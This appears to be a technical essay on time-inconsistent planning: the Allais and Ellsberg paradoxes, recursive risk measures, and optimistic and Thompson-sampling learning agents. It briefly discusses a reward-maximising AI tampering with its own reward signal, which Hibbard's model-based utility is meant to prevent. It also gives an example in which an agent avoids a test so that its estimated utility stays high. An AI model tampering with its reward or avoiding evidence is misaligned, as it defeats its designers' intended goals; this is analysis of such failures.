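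Stronger probability weighting makes the problem worse. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024), a simulated gambler observes what he actually does, makes a new plan that assumes he will do it again, and repeats this until his plan matches his behavior. He needs more rounds when he distorts probabilities more.

People do reverse their plans in the way Barberis predicted. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2023), Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues studied about 190,000 traders at a brokerage that requires a gain limit and a loss limit for every position. Most traders planned to sell at a loss that was smaller than the gain they would wait for. They then allowed larger losses as prices fell, and sold before reaching their gain limit when prices rose. Traders may have learned something from the price movements, so these changes alone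 are weak evidence of inconsistency.

The experiments, with 2,621 people, exclude that explanation because the bets were fair and people knew the odds. More than 80% of advance plans were to continue after gains and stop after losses, and only 7% were the reverse. Yet people who decided as they went along were more likely to stop after winning. More people started gambling when their limits were binding, which suggests that some foresaw the problem. But just as many started when they could change their limits later, and most of those people then departed from their plans. Heimer and colleagues show that quasi-hyperbolic discounting does not explain the pattern, so these reversals are not just a form of present bias.

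### The Allais choices and the independence axiom

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people prefer the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

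We can draw both choices as trees that differ in only one prize. With probability 89%, the person receives that prize, which is 100 million in one tree and nothing in the other. With probability 11%, she chooses between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Someone with the common preferences therefore lets her decision on one branch depend on the prize on the other branch, as the mean-variance agent does.

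The *independence axiom* rules this out. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, whatever outcome the two gambles otherwise share. Expected utility satisfies the axiom because the shared outcome adds the same amount to the expected utility of both gambles.

Time consistency implies the axiom if we add two assumptions. One is *consequentialism*, which Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, define as choosing without regard to risks that are already past. The other is that the agent judges a plan only by the probabilities of its final outcomes.

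Suppose an agent prefers A to B and has some chance of reaching a point where it must choose between them, and otherwise gets C. By consequentialism, it will choose A if it reaches that point. If it is time-consistent, it must also prefer at the start to plan for A. If only the final odds matter, it must then prefer the chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. The independence axiom requires this same preference. An agent that violates the axiom must therefore give up time consistency, consequentialism, or the assumption that only the final odds matter. Whether this makes it irrational is a separate question.

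In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky tested for a simpler violation of the axiom by presenting the same odds in one stage and in two, with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds.

| Choice | Chose 3,000 | Chose 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% | 20% |
| One stage: a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% | 65% |
| Two stages: a 75% chance of ending with nothing; otherwise 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 78% | 22% |

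In the two-stage version, people had to choose before they knew whether they would reach the second stage. Their final odds were therefore a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, as in the one-stage version, but they chose almost as if they had already reached the second stage. If people in general chose this way, they would keep to their plans in this tree by giving up the assumption that only final odds matter. The experiment doesn't show whether people would keep to their plans, because nobody chose again after learning that they had reached the second stage.

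### Evaluating one step at a time

An agent can make the same approach its general method. It starts at the end of the tree and replaces each uncertain continuation with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount it considers just as good. One step earlier, it applies its attitude to risk to these amounts alone, and so on back to the start. In the notation of the earlier proof,

$$V^{*}(h) = \max_a F_{h,a}\bigl(V^{*}(hao_1),\, V^{*}(hao_2), \ldots\bigr)$$

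where F is any rule for combining the values of the branches that never gives a lower result when one of those values rises. The earlier proof relied on no other property of averages, so the action tree again gives an optimal policy. If F always gives a higher result when a branch that can occur improves, a policy that is optimal at the start also stays optimal wherever it leads.

Mean minus variance does not satisfy the condition on F, since raising the value of heads from 1 to 2 lowers the score from 0.25 to 0. Applying this measure one step at a time therefore leaves the coin example as inconsistent as before.

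David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a general theory of such recursive preferences in 1978. In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a version that economists now use widely:

$$V_t = \bigl[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\rho} + \beta\,\mu_t^{\rho}\bigr]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \mu_t = \bigl(E_t[V_{t+1}^{\alpha}]\bigr)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at date t, $\mu_t$ is the certainty equivalent of everything after it, and β is the weight on the future. The parameter α sets the attitude to risk, and ρ sets the willingness to move consumption between dates. In ordinary discounted expected utility, α and ρ must be equal.

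*Nested risk measures* apply the same method to measures such as CVaR. The agent takes the CVaR of the last step, then the CVaR of the resulting numbers one step earlier, and so on. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) uses a definition under which a risk measure is time-consistent exactly when it is built from one-step measures in this way.

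### What the repair costs

An agent that evaluates a prospect one step at a time usually cares when it learns things, even if it can't act on them. Suppose a prospect yields 0 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4, and the agent values it by CVaR at the 50% level, which is the average of the worst half of outcomes. If the agent learns the result all at once, the prospect is worth 2. Now suppose two fair coins decide the result, one after the other, and the agent gets 0 only if both land tails. If the first lands tails, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is 0, so the prospect is then worth 0. At the start, the worst half is a first toss of tails, so the whole prospect is also worth 0. The final odds are the same in both cases, but the agent would give up as much as 2 to learn the result all at once instead of in stages.

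Other recursive agents prefer early news. One example is an agent that adds today's consumption to the certainty equivalent of the future, which it calculates as a geometric mean. It will consume 6 on day 1 and, depending on a fair coin, 2 or 18 on day 2. If it learns the result only on day 2, the prospect is worth 6 + √(2 × 18) = 12. If it learns the result before day 1, its total will be 8 or 24, so the prospect is worth √(8 × 24), or about 13.9. The agent would give up about a quarter of its consumption on day 1 to learn the result early, even though it can't act on the news.

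Beiglböck and colleagues prove that few risk measures avoid this. They consider measures in which adding a sure loss raises the risk by the same amount and every possible loss counts. If such a measure is time-consistent and depends only on the odds of the final outcomes, it must have the *entropic* form

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log E\bigl[e^{\gamma X}\bigr]$$

where X is the loss, or be one of the two limiting cases, the expected loss and the worst case. This holds even with only two periods. For finite γ, the agent is simply maximising expected utility, with an exponential utility function if γ is not zero. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) reaches a similar result for a family called shortfall risk measures, which are time-consistent only if their loss function is exponential or linear. An agent that wants to use CVaR at an intermediate level, and to be time-consistent,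 therefore has to care how its information arrives.

The agent may also end up optimising something quite different from its original objective. Gagne and Dayan extend their example by adding a remote chance of −5 in the bad state and letting the agent avoid the whole path by accepting a sure −4. The chance of −5 is one in ten thousand at the start and one in a thousand in the bad state. If the agent sets out and plans to choose the safer action in the bad state, the worst 10% of its outcomes average −0.005 at the start. But nested CVaR considers the worst 10% at every step, and each step towards the −5 has a probability of 10%, so setting out is valued at −5. The agent therefore takes the sure −4.

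The difference also appears in a simulated grid where an agent gains 3 for reaching a goal, loses 2 for quitting, and loses 15 for slipping into lava. Gagne and Dayan set the CVaR level at 18%. An agent that adjusts its level to stay with its original plan heads for the goal from every square. An agent that reapplies plain CVaR at every step sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips towards the lava. An agent that uses nested CVaR quits immediately.

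Rank-dependent preferences raise a similar difficulty. Sarin and Wakker find that an agent that applies them one stage at a time has rank-dependent preferences over whole plans only if it departs from expected utility in at most one stage.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a given policy and constructs nested risk measures under which it is time-consistent, subject to a technical assumption. We therefore learn little from knowing that a policy is time-consistent under some nested measure, unless the agent has an independent reason to judge risk by that measure.

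## Agents that act on their best current hypothesis

The gambler, the firm and the mean-variance agent all know the odds when they abandon their plans. An agent that doesn't know the odds can abandon a plan because it plans at first as though one hypothesis were true and later as though another were, even if its tastes never change and it discounts geometrically.

Sunehag and Hutter describe a broad family of such agents, meant for learners that can keep only a few hypotheses at a time and plan only over a much shorter period than their designers care about. At each step, a *hypothesis-generating function* takes the history so far and returns a finite set of hypotheses. A *decision function* takes this set and returns an action. The history affects the action only through the set, so the agent carries no plan over from one step to the next unless its designer adds one.

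A decision function is *strictly rational* if, for some weighting of the hypotheses, the action it chooses begins a policy with the highest weighted average value. It is *optimistic* if the action it chooses begins a policy that, under some hypothesis in the set, has the highest value any policy has under any of the hypotheses.

An agent can be strictly rational at every step and still be time-inconsistent, because the definition of strict rationality allows different weights at each step. A Bayesian agent is consistent because its later weights follow from its earlier ones by Bayes' rule. The initial value of a policy therefore splits into one part for each observation, and after each observation the agent will try to maximise the corresponding part.

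The optimist takes a maximum over hypotheses instead of an average, and a maximum does not split up in this way. Write $V^{\pi}_i(o)$ for the value of a policy π under hypothesis $i$ once the agent has observed $o$. Even if every hypothesis gives each observation the same probability $p(o)$, we have only

$$\max_i \sum_o p(o)\, V^{\pi}_i(o) \;\le\; \sum_o p(o) \max_i V^{\pi}_i(o)$$

On the left, the agent uses one hypothesis for the whole plan, as the optimist does at the start. On the right, it can use a different hypothesis after each observation, as the optimist does later.

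### The optimist on the two-hypothesis tree

In the tree with two hypotheses, the agent can take a sure reward of 0.475 or continue. If it continues, it sees one of two equally likely signals and then chooses x or y. Action x yields 0.5 under hypothesis 1, action y yields 0.9 under hypothesis 2 after signal A, and all other payoffs are zero. A Bayesian agent that gives the two hypotheses equal weight takes the sure reward.

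The optimist continues instead, planning to choose x after either signal, which is worth 0.5 under hypothesis 1. If A appears, the optimist compares x, worth 0.5 under hypothesis 1, with y, worth 0.9 under hypothesis 2, and switches to y. If B appears, it chooses x as planned.

The policy the optimist actually follows is therefore "y after A, x after B", which is worth 0.25 under hypothesis 1 and 0.45 under hypothesis 2. By the optimist's initial standard, this policy is worth 0.45, less than the sure reward of 0.475 that the optimist refused. The sure reward would have been better under both hypotheses.

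Signal A was not evidence for either hypothesis, since it had the same probability under both. The agent switched because it no longer had to plan for signal B. Under hypothesis 2, no action yields a reward after B, so at the start the 0.9 available after A contributed only 0.45 to the plan's value. Once A had appeared, the 0.9 counted in full.

A Bayesian agent that gives both hypotheses positive weight can't end up in this position. If another policy were better under both hypotheses, it would also have a higher weighted average, and the agent would have chosen it.

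Sunehag and Hutter analyse the optimist using a hybrid environment, which at each step follows whichever hypothesis the optimist is acting on. They prove that the optimist's policy is worth at least as much in the hybrid as the optimist expected at the start. In the tree, the hybrid follows hypothesis 2 after A and hypothesis 1 after B, so the policy is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, while the optimist expected 0.5. If the hybrid were a third hypothesis in the set, the optimist would plan from the start to choose y after A, and would keep to this plan. But if one of the original hypotheses is true, this consistency would not make the optimist any better off, because it would still get at most 0.45 on average.

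### Keeping a hypothesis until something contradicts it

The optimist's problem disappears if its hypotheses are deterministic. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an optimist with a finite set of such hypotheses, one of which is true. It discards a hypothesis as soon as an observation contradicts it. They prove that if the agent discounts geometrically, its chosen hypothesis and policy remain the most optimistic pair until an observation contradicts the hypothesis.

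Suppose that the agent has followed its plan for some steps, its hypothesis has survived, and another surviving hypothesis now allows a better continuation. Both hypotheses correctly predicted every reward so far, so under the other hypothesis, a plan with the same first steps and the better continuation would have been worth more at the start than the plan the agent chose. This contradicts the assumption that the agent chose the most optimistic plan. The argument fails with chance events, because the initial value then also includes branches that did not occur.

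A *conservative* agent keeps its hypothesis until an observation contradicts it, whereas a *liberal* agent chooses the most optimistic hypothesis again at every step. If the hypotheses are deterministic, the liberal agent can switch before an observation contradicts its current hypothesis only if the new one is equally optimistic.

Both agents eventually act optimally, and Sunehag and Hutter bound the number of mistakes they make first. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true hypothesis, the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable value on at most

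$$(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)\,\frac{-\log\bigl(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. With 11 hypotheses, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 460 steps. At this discount rate, everything after the next 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total. If the agent's hypothesis survives those 44 steps, the agent collects the rewards it expected, and its optimism ensures that it expected at least as much as the true environment allows. A larger shortfall is therefore possible only shortly before a contradiction, and there can be at most ten contradictions.

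The bound grows with the number of hypotheses. If the environment has 20 unknown yes-or-no features that never change, there are 1,048,576 hypotheses, and the bound is about 48 million steps. Sunehag and Hutter reduce the bound by building hypotheses out of *laws*, each of which predicts only some features of the next observation. In this example, 40 laws are enough, one for each possible value of each feature. A single observation can rule out a law and every hypothesis that contains it. At most 20 contradictions can occur, so the bound falls to about 920 steps.

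When hypotheses involve chance, observations may never strictly contradict a false hypothesis. The agent can instead discard any hypothesis whose probability for the history is less than a fraction $z$ of the best-fitting hypothesis's. Sunehag and Hutter show that with 11 hypotheses and $z$ = 0.01, the agent has at least a 90% chance of eventually staying as close to optimal as one likes. They consider only liberal agents in this setting, because a hypothesis can stop being the most optimistic one without becoming implausible.

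In the two-hypothesis tree, a conservative agent would keep hypothesis 1 after signal A and choose x as planned, so it would be time-consistent. Its policy is worth 0.5 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, which averages 0.25 with equal weights. The liberal agent's policy averages 0.35, so time consistency does not guarantee a higher average value.

### The most probable hypothesis, or a random one

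Many learners act on the hypothesis they currently consider most probable. For these learners, the hypothesis-generating function returns a single hypothesis, so every decision is strictly rational.

Suppose hypothesis 1 has weight 0.55 in the same tree, and A now has probability 0.4 under hypothesis 1 and 0.6 under hypothesis 2. The agent plans on hypothesis 1, so it turns down the 0.475 and expects to earn 0.5 by choosing x. If A appears, the weight of hypothesis 2 rises to about 0.55, and the agent switches to y. Under hypothesis 1, the policy it actually follows is worth only 0.3.

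In this version A is evidence, and the agent is right to revise its opinion. Its mistake was initially planning as if hypothesis 1 were certain. An agent certain of hypothesis 1 would have dismissed A as chance, but this agent was going to change its mind whenever A appeared, and its plan did not account for that.

In *Thompson sampling*, proposed in 1933 for slot-machine problems, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. The agent's behavior depends on how long it keeps each draw. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Ortega and Braun redrew at every step, while Strens advised keeping a draw for about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead.

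In the original tree with equal weights, a Thompson sampler that draws hypothesis 2 takes the sure reward, because going on is worth at most 0.45 under that hypothesis. If it draws hypothesis 1, it goes on and plans to choose x. If it then redraws after A, it has an even chance of switching to y. The table compares the expected rewards of different agents, assuming the Thompson sampler first draws hypothesis 1 and chooses x after B.

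| Agent | Policy it follows | Under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, equal weights | Take the sure reward | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Liberal optimist | Go on; y after A, x after B | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Conservative optimist | Go on; x after either signal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thompson sampler that redraws | Go on; x or y at random after A, x after B | 0.375 | 0.225 |

A Thompson sampler that keeps its draw behaves like the conservative optimist once it has gone on.

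Leike and colleagues have the agent keep each hypothesis it draws for an *effective horizon*, a period long enough to contain almost all of the discount weight. With γ = 0.9, for example, 44 steps contain all but 1% of the weight. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero if the true environment is on its list of hypotheses, even if the list is infinite.

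Keeping a draw can also lead to repeated mistakes. In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and earn 1/2 per step, or leave on a two-step journey to a possibly better place. Under one hypothesis the route never opens, and under each of the others it opens at a particular date. If the route in fact never opens, the agent will still keep drawing hypotheses under which it is already open, and each time it will set out. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it keeps its draw and continues. If γ is 0.9, turning back is worth 0.45 and continuing is worth at most 0.405. The agent makes this mistake infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step could avoid these mistakes, under strong assumptions about discounting.

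*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) describes an agent that redraws its hypothesis at random times. The agent plans with a discount factor of γ and redraws at each step with probability 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, a draw lasts 100 steps on average, and the agent has a probability of 0.99^h of still following it after h steps. The agent gives the same weight, 0.99^h, to a reward h steps away, so in effect it discounts the reward by the chance that it will have dropped the plan before collecting it.

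In this work, the designer wants to maximize total reward without discounting, so γ is only a setting of the algorithm. For S states, A actions and a run of T steps, Xu and colleagues set γ to $1 - \sqrt{SA/T}$. With 25 states, 4 actions and a million steps, this gives 0.99. The total loss compared with the best policy then grows roughly with the square root of T, so the loss per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. With a fixed γ, the loss per step would not approach zero, because the agent would keep redrawing and planning short-sightedly at the same rate.

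### Adding hypotheses later

An agent that can't consider every possible hypothesis at once may start with a few and add others over time. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that each addition "temporarily breaks time-consistency". If the new hypothesis is the most optimistic, it can change the agent's plan even when every observation has matched the old hypothesis.

If the new hypothesis is a real discovery, the agent has to draw a new tree, like the householder whose neighbour turns up with a spraying machine. But in this design the hypotheses come from a fixed list, and a fixed rule determines when to add the next one, so the agent could in principle have taken them all into account from the beginning. A Bayesian agent does this by giving every hypothesis on the list a positive weight at the start, although the calculations may be impossible in practice.

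If the hypotheses are deterministic, each one added after the true hypothesis can cause at most twice as many errors as a single contradiction, or about 92 with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Some can occur just before the addition, and others just before an observation contradicts the new hypothesis. Adding hypotheses slowly can limit errors, but the agent may then wait longer for the true one. For an agent that cares only about its next reward, Sunehag and Hutter give a schedule under which the share of steps with errors tends to zero and every hypothesis on the list eventually enters the set.

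### The case for optimism

Sunehag and Hutter know that an optimistic agent does not maximise expected value. They defend optimism as a way to make an agent explore when it can't plan far enough ahead to calculate the value of exploring.

One of their examples is a row of six squares. The agent starts on the first square, where it earns nothing. It loses 1 point per step on the next four squares, and on the last it either earns or loses 1 point per step. With γ = 0.9, walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the last square earns points. If it doesn't, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. An agent that gives both possibilities equal weight therefore stays where it is and never finds out which is true, while the optimist walks to the end. Staying is a bad decision if the agent's designer cares equally about each of the next million steps, because walking to the end risks 9 points for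 an even chance of almost a million.

Some other learners have separate exploration phases, in which they try whatever they are most uncertain about. Sunehag and Hutter consider this irrational. If one option yields between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, they see no reason to investigate the first, however uncertain it is. An optimist would choose an option that yields between 0.2 and 0.85 over both, because it might turn out to be the best.

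Relaxing the rules for betting allows for optimism. An agent must still accept a bet if it rejects the reverse bet, but it may now also accept both. If it rejects each of several bets, it must reject their combination, and it must reject any bet that is certain to lose. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and accepted every bet that is favourable under at least one of them. Swapping acceptance and rejection in the rules gives a pessimistic agent.

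The obvious objection is that an optimist may accept two bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose it thinks the chance of rain could be either 30% or 70%. It will accept a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1.5 if it stays dry, because at 70% the bet is worth 0.25 on average. It will also accept a bet that wins 1 if it stays dry and loses 1.5 if it rains, which is worth the same at 30%. If it takes both, it loses 0.5 whatever the weather. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent doesn't take several bets at once, and that accepting bets may be its only way to learn about the world.

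The two-hypothesis tree weakens the first part of this reply. Going on amounts to a bet on hypothesis 1, and choosing y after A amounts to a bet on hypothesis 2. The agent makes these bets one at a time, but together they leave it worse off than if it had taken the sure reward, whichever hypothesis is true.

The second part is more defensible. Suppose the agent faces this tree many times and the same hypothesis is true throughout. Whichever signal appears first, the optimist learns from its payoff which hypothesis is true. If it is hypothesis 1, the optimist earns 0.225 less on average than the sure reward in the first round, but it can then earn 0.5 per round instead of 0.475 and recover the loss in nine more rounds. If it is hypothesis 2, the optimist earns 0.025 less on average in the first round and takes the sure reward from then on. A Bayesian agent that plans only one round at a time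 takes the sure reward forever and learns nothing.

But an agent can explore without being inconsistent. The conservative optimist, which keeps to its plan, also learns the truth in the first round. So does a Bayesian agent that plans over all the rounds, if more than ten rounds remain after the first. This Bayesian agent would choose the same actions in the first round as the liberal optimist, y after A and x after B, but it would have planned them from the start. Optimism is therefore most useful to an agent that can't plan over the whole period its designer cares about.

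Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the agent knows that one pays 1 − ε on every play. Exactly one of the n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that discounts enough plays the known machine. Over 100 plays with n = 100 and ε = 0.001, it loses 0.1 in total, while a Thompson sampler loses about 50 searching for the best machine. An optimistic agent would also search, because under every hypothesis some other machine pays slightly more than the known one.

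The guarantees also don't account for irreversible mistakes, because they compare the agent only with the best it can still do from its present history. An agent that destroys all its prospects on the first day counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent certain to become optimal in this sense has to explore every trap, since a trap might contain hidden treasure.

### Utilities that depend on the hypothesis

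In some designs, the agent's hypothesis affects what it values as well as what it expects to happen. An agent that maximises a reward signal may do best by tampering with the signal. To avoid this, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that the agent learn a model of its environment and that its utility be defined in terms of the variables in that model. For example, the utility might be 1 if John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the agent would have to find the part of its model that corresponds to his health. Tampering with its observations would not raise this utility, because it would not make him healthier.

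As the agent learns, its model changes, and its utility may come to refer to something else. Whether this makes the agent inconsistent depends on which model it uses to judge the future. If it judges all possible futures by its present model, it can get a new utility each time it revises the model, much as the today-first householder did each day. If it instead judges each possible history by the model it would have learned from that history, it has a single fixed utility over histories. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), says that a model-based utility must be a function of the entire history because the model depends on that entire history.

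A fixed utility of this kind can still have odd effects if the agent uses only its most probable model. Suppose John Smith is healthy in a model with weight 0.6 and ill in one with weight 0.4. If the agent never tests him, the model in which he is healthy remains the most probable, so the agent's utility is 1. If it tests him, its expected utility is only 0.6. The agent would therefore plan to avoid the test and keep to that plan, even though the test doesn't affect his health.

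In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Heinisch asks how an agent should plan if it knows that its utility function will change. The agent could judge everything by its present utility function and assume that it will keep acting on that function. Heinisch objects that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent because it pursues opportunities that it predictably will not take.

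A commenter gave an example in which the agent chooses A or B twice. It now values the sequence AA at 10, AB at −1, BA at 0 and BB at 1, but the values of AA and AB will swap before the second choice. The agent chooses A, hoping for AA, and then chooses B, which leaves it with −1 by its original utility. If it had foreseen its second choice, it would have chosen B both times and received 1. The optimist in the two-hypothesis tree makes the same kind of mistake when it goes on in order to choose x after A.

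Heinisch doubted that an agent modelled on AIXI could foresee its own later choices, because AIXI does not treat itself as part of the environment. Another commenter proposed an agent that predicts what each of its later selves will choose and judges the results by its present utility. This agent is like a group of players with different goals, with one player for each utility it will have.

Alex Mennen took a different approach in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, which avoids changes in utility altogether. Each hypothesis is a computer program $q$ that might be running the world. The program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including what the agent can't observe, so Mennen defines a utility $U(q, y)$ for each program $q$ and sequence of actions $y$. The agent then chooses a policy π to maximise

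$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\; U\bigl(q,\, y^{\pi q}\bigr)$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits and $y^{\pi q}$ is the sequence of actions that π produces if $q$ is running the world.

As the agent learns, it drops the programs that don't fit its observations, but the weights and utilities of the others stay the same. Bayes' rule would also divide the remaining weights by their total, but this doesn't change the ranking of policies. Each program produces only one observation after any action, so it belongs to a single branch. The agent can therefore choose the best continuation on each branch separately, as in the proof for ordinary action trees. Such an agent would expect a utility of 0.6 from John Smith's health with or without the test, so it would have no reason to avoid the test.

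Someone still has to define the utility for every program, which includes recognising John Smith in any program that might contain him. The scale of the utilities matters too, because doubling all the utilities under one program has the same effect as doubling that program's weight.

If the agent can act forever, Mennen's design has the stopping problem described earlier, in which an agent that always takes the action with the highest upper limit never stops. To exclude such cases, Mennen requires that $U$ be bounded and, for each program, continuous in the sequence of actions.

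Mennen proves that, under this condition, the step-by-step agent achieves the highest possible value. After each action, the agent can still get as close as it likes to that value. There is therefore a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value and which agree with the agent's policy at more and more histories. Finitely many programs have nearly all the weight, and under each of them the utilities of these policies approach the utility of the agent's policy. The agent's policy therefore has the highest possible value.

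## Planning for the worst case over a set of probabilities

Whereas an optimist judges each plan by the most favourable hypothesis in its set, a cautious agent can judge it by the least favourable. Economists use the cautious rule to describe people who dislike *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty represented by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Like a maximum over hypotheses, a minimum does not split into separate minimums for each observation, so a cautious agent can also abandon its plans even though its tastes have not changed.

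### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. You can bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. But if green also wins in both bets, they prefer "blue or green" to "red or green". Both times they choose the bet with known chances, one third for red and two thirds for "blue or green".

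No single probability distribution is consistent with both choices. Someone who prefers red to blue must think red is more probable, but if they also prefer "blue or green" to "red or green", they must think blue is more probable, because green adds the same probability to both bets.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows both choices. The agent has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions, values each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

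$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; E^{\pi}_p[u]$$

The rule is called *maximin expected utility*. For the urn, the set contains one distribution for each possible number of blue balls, from 0 to 60. If the prize is worth 1, a bet on red has a worst-case expected value of 1/3, and a bet on blue has a worst case of 0. A bet on "blue or green" is worth 2/3 whatever the proportion of blue to green, and a bet on "red or green" is worth only 1/3 if there are no green balls.

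### The urn in two stages

Now suppose that green always wins, and that the agent learns whether the ball is green before choosing between red and blue. Planning to choose red is then a bet on "red or green", and planning to choose blue is a bet on "blue or green". The agent therefore plans at the start to choose blue.

If the ball is not green, the agent updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. With $b$ blue balls in the urn, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The worst-case probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent drops its plan and chooses red.

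| Plan, if green also wins | Worst case at the start | Worst case after "not green" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose red | 1/3 | **1/3** |
| Choose blue | **2/3** | 0 |

The worst urn for a bet on blue has no blue balls. At the start, this urn does not hurt the plan, because it contains 60 green balls and green also wins. Once the agent knows that the ball is not green, a bet on blue is certain to lose with this urn.

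Let $V^{\pi}_p(o)$ be the expected utility of a policy π under the distribution $p$ after the observation $o$. For any set of distributions,

$$\min_{p} \sum_o p(o)\, V^{\pi}_p(o) \;\ge\; \min_{p} \sum_o p(o)\, \min_{q} V^{\pi}_q(o)$$

The left side uses one worst-case distribution for the whole policy, while the right side can use a different one after each observation.

The reversal still occurs without the extreme urns. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) let the number of blue balls range only from 15 to 45. At the start, "blue or green" beats "red or green" by a worst-case probability of 2/3 to 1/2, but after the news red beats blue by 2/5 to 1/3.

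### Enlarging the set

Epstein and Schneider prove that, under some further conditions on its tastes, a maximin agent is time-consistent exactly when its set of distributions is *rectangular* and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the next observation from one distribution in the set with the probabilities of what follows each observation from others always gives a distribution in the set. When the set is rectangular, the two sides of the inequality above are equal.

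The urn's set is not rectangular. It contains a distribution under which the ball cannot be green (60 blue balls), and one under which a ball that isn't green must be red (60 green balls). No distribution in the set has both properties, because the ball would then have to be red.

To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add the missing combinations. The chance that the ball is not green and the chance that a non-green ball is red can then each be anything from 1/3 to 1, independently of each other. The worst case for "blue or green" falls to 0, while the worst case for "red or green" is still 1/3. The agent plans from the start to choose red and keeps to this plan. But it no longer has the preference that Ellsberg described, and it evaluates bets as if all 90 balls could be red when it knows that only 30 are. With Epstein and Schneider's narrower range, "red or green" also has the better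 worst case, 1/2 compared with 4/9.

Epstein and Schneider accept that this is a poor description of how people treat the urn. They distinguish the set of probability models an agent thinks possible from the larger set that represents its choices. The larger set also reflects the agent's reasoning backwards through the tree. An agent can use it without thinking that the urn could be full of red balls, although it will choose as if it did.

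They consider rectangular sets more natural where an agent thinks about uncertainty one step at a time. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the agent knows only that the chance of going up is between 40% and 60% and may differ from step to step, its set is already rectangular. If the agent also knows that the chance $p$ is the same at every step, requiring a rectangular set makes the agent too pessimistic. A bet that the first two moves will be in the same direction wins with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least 50%. The rectangular set allows a 40% chance of going up after an upward move and a 60% chance after a downward one, so the worst-case chance of winning is 40%.

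Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If it first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is 1/3 in every distribution, but the enlarged set would not be. An agent that wants a rectangular set therefore has to know what it will learn, and in what order, before choosing one.

Evaluating plans step by step also limits agents that handle ambiguity in other ways. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes, such an agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that adding the same sure amount of utility to every outcome does not change how cautious the agent is about ambiguous bets.

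### Robust Markov decision processes

The same issue arises in engineering. A *Markov decision process* is a planning problem in which the present state contains everything in the history that matters for the future. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the planner doesn't know the exact probabilities of moving between states, and looks for the policy with the best worst case. Suppose the set of possible probabilities is rectangular, so that the probabilities for one state, action and step place no limits on those for any other. The planner can then work backwards from the last step:

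$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Bigl[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{t+1}(s') \Bigr]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state. The minimum never falls when one of the later values rises. This property is enough for the proof, as it was for the one-step measures of risk, so the action tree gives an optimal policy.

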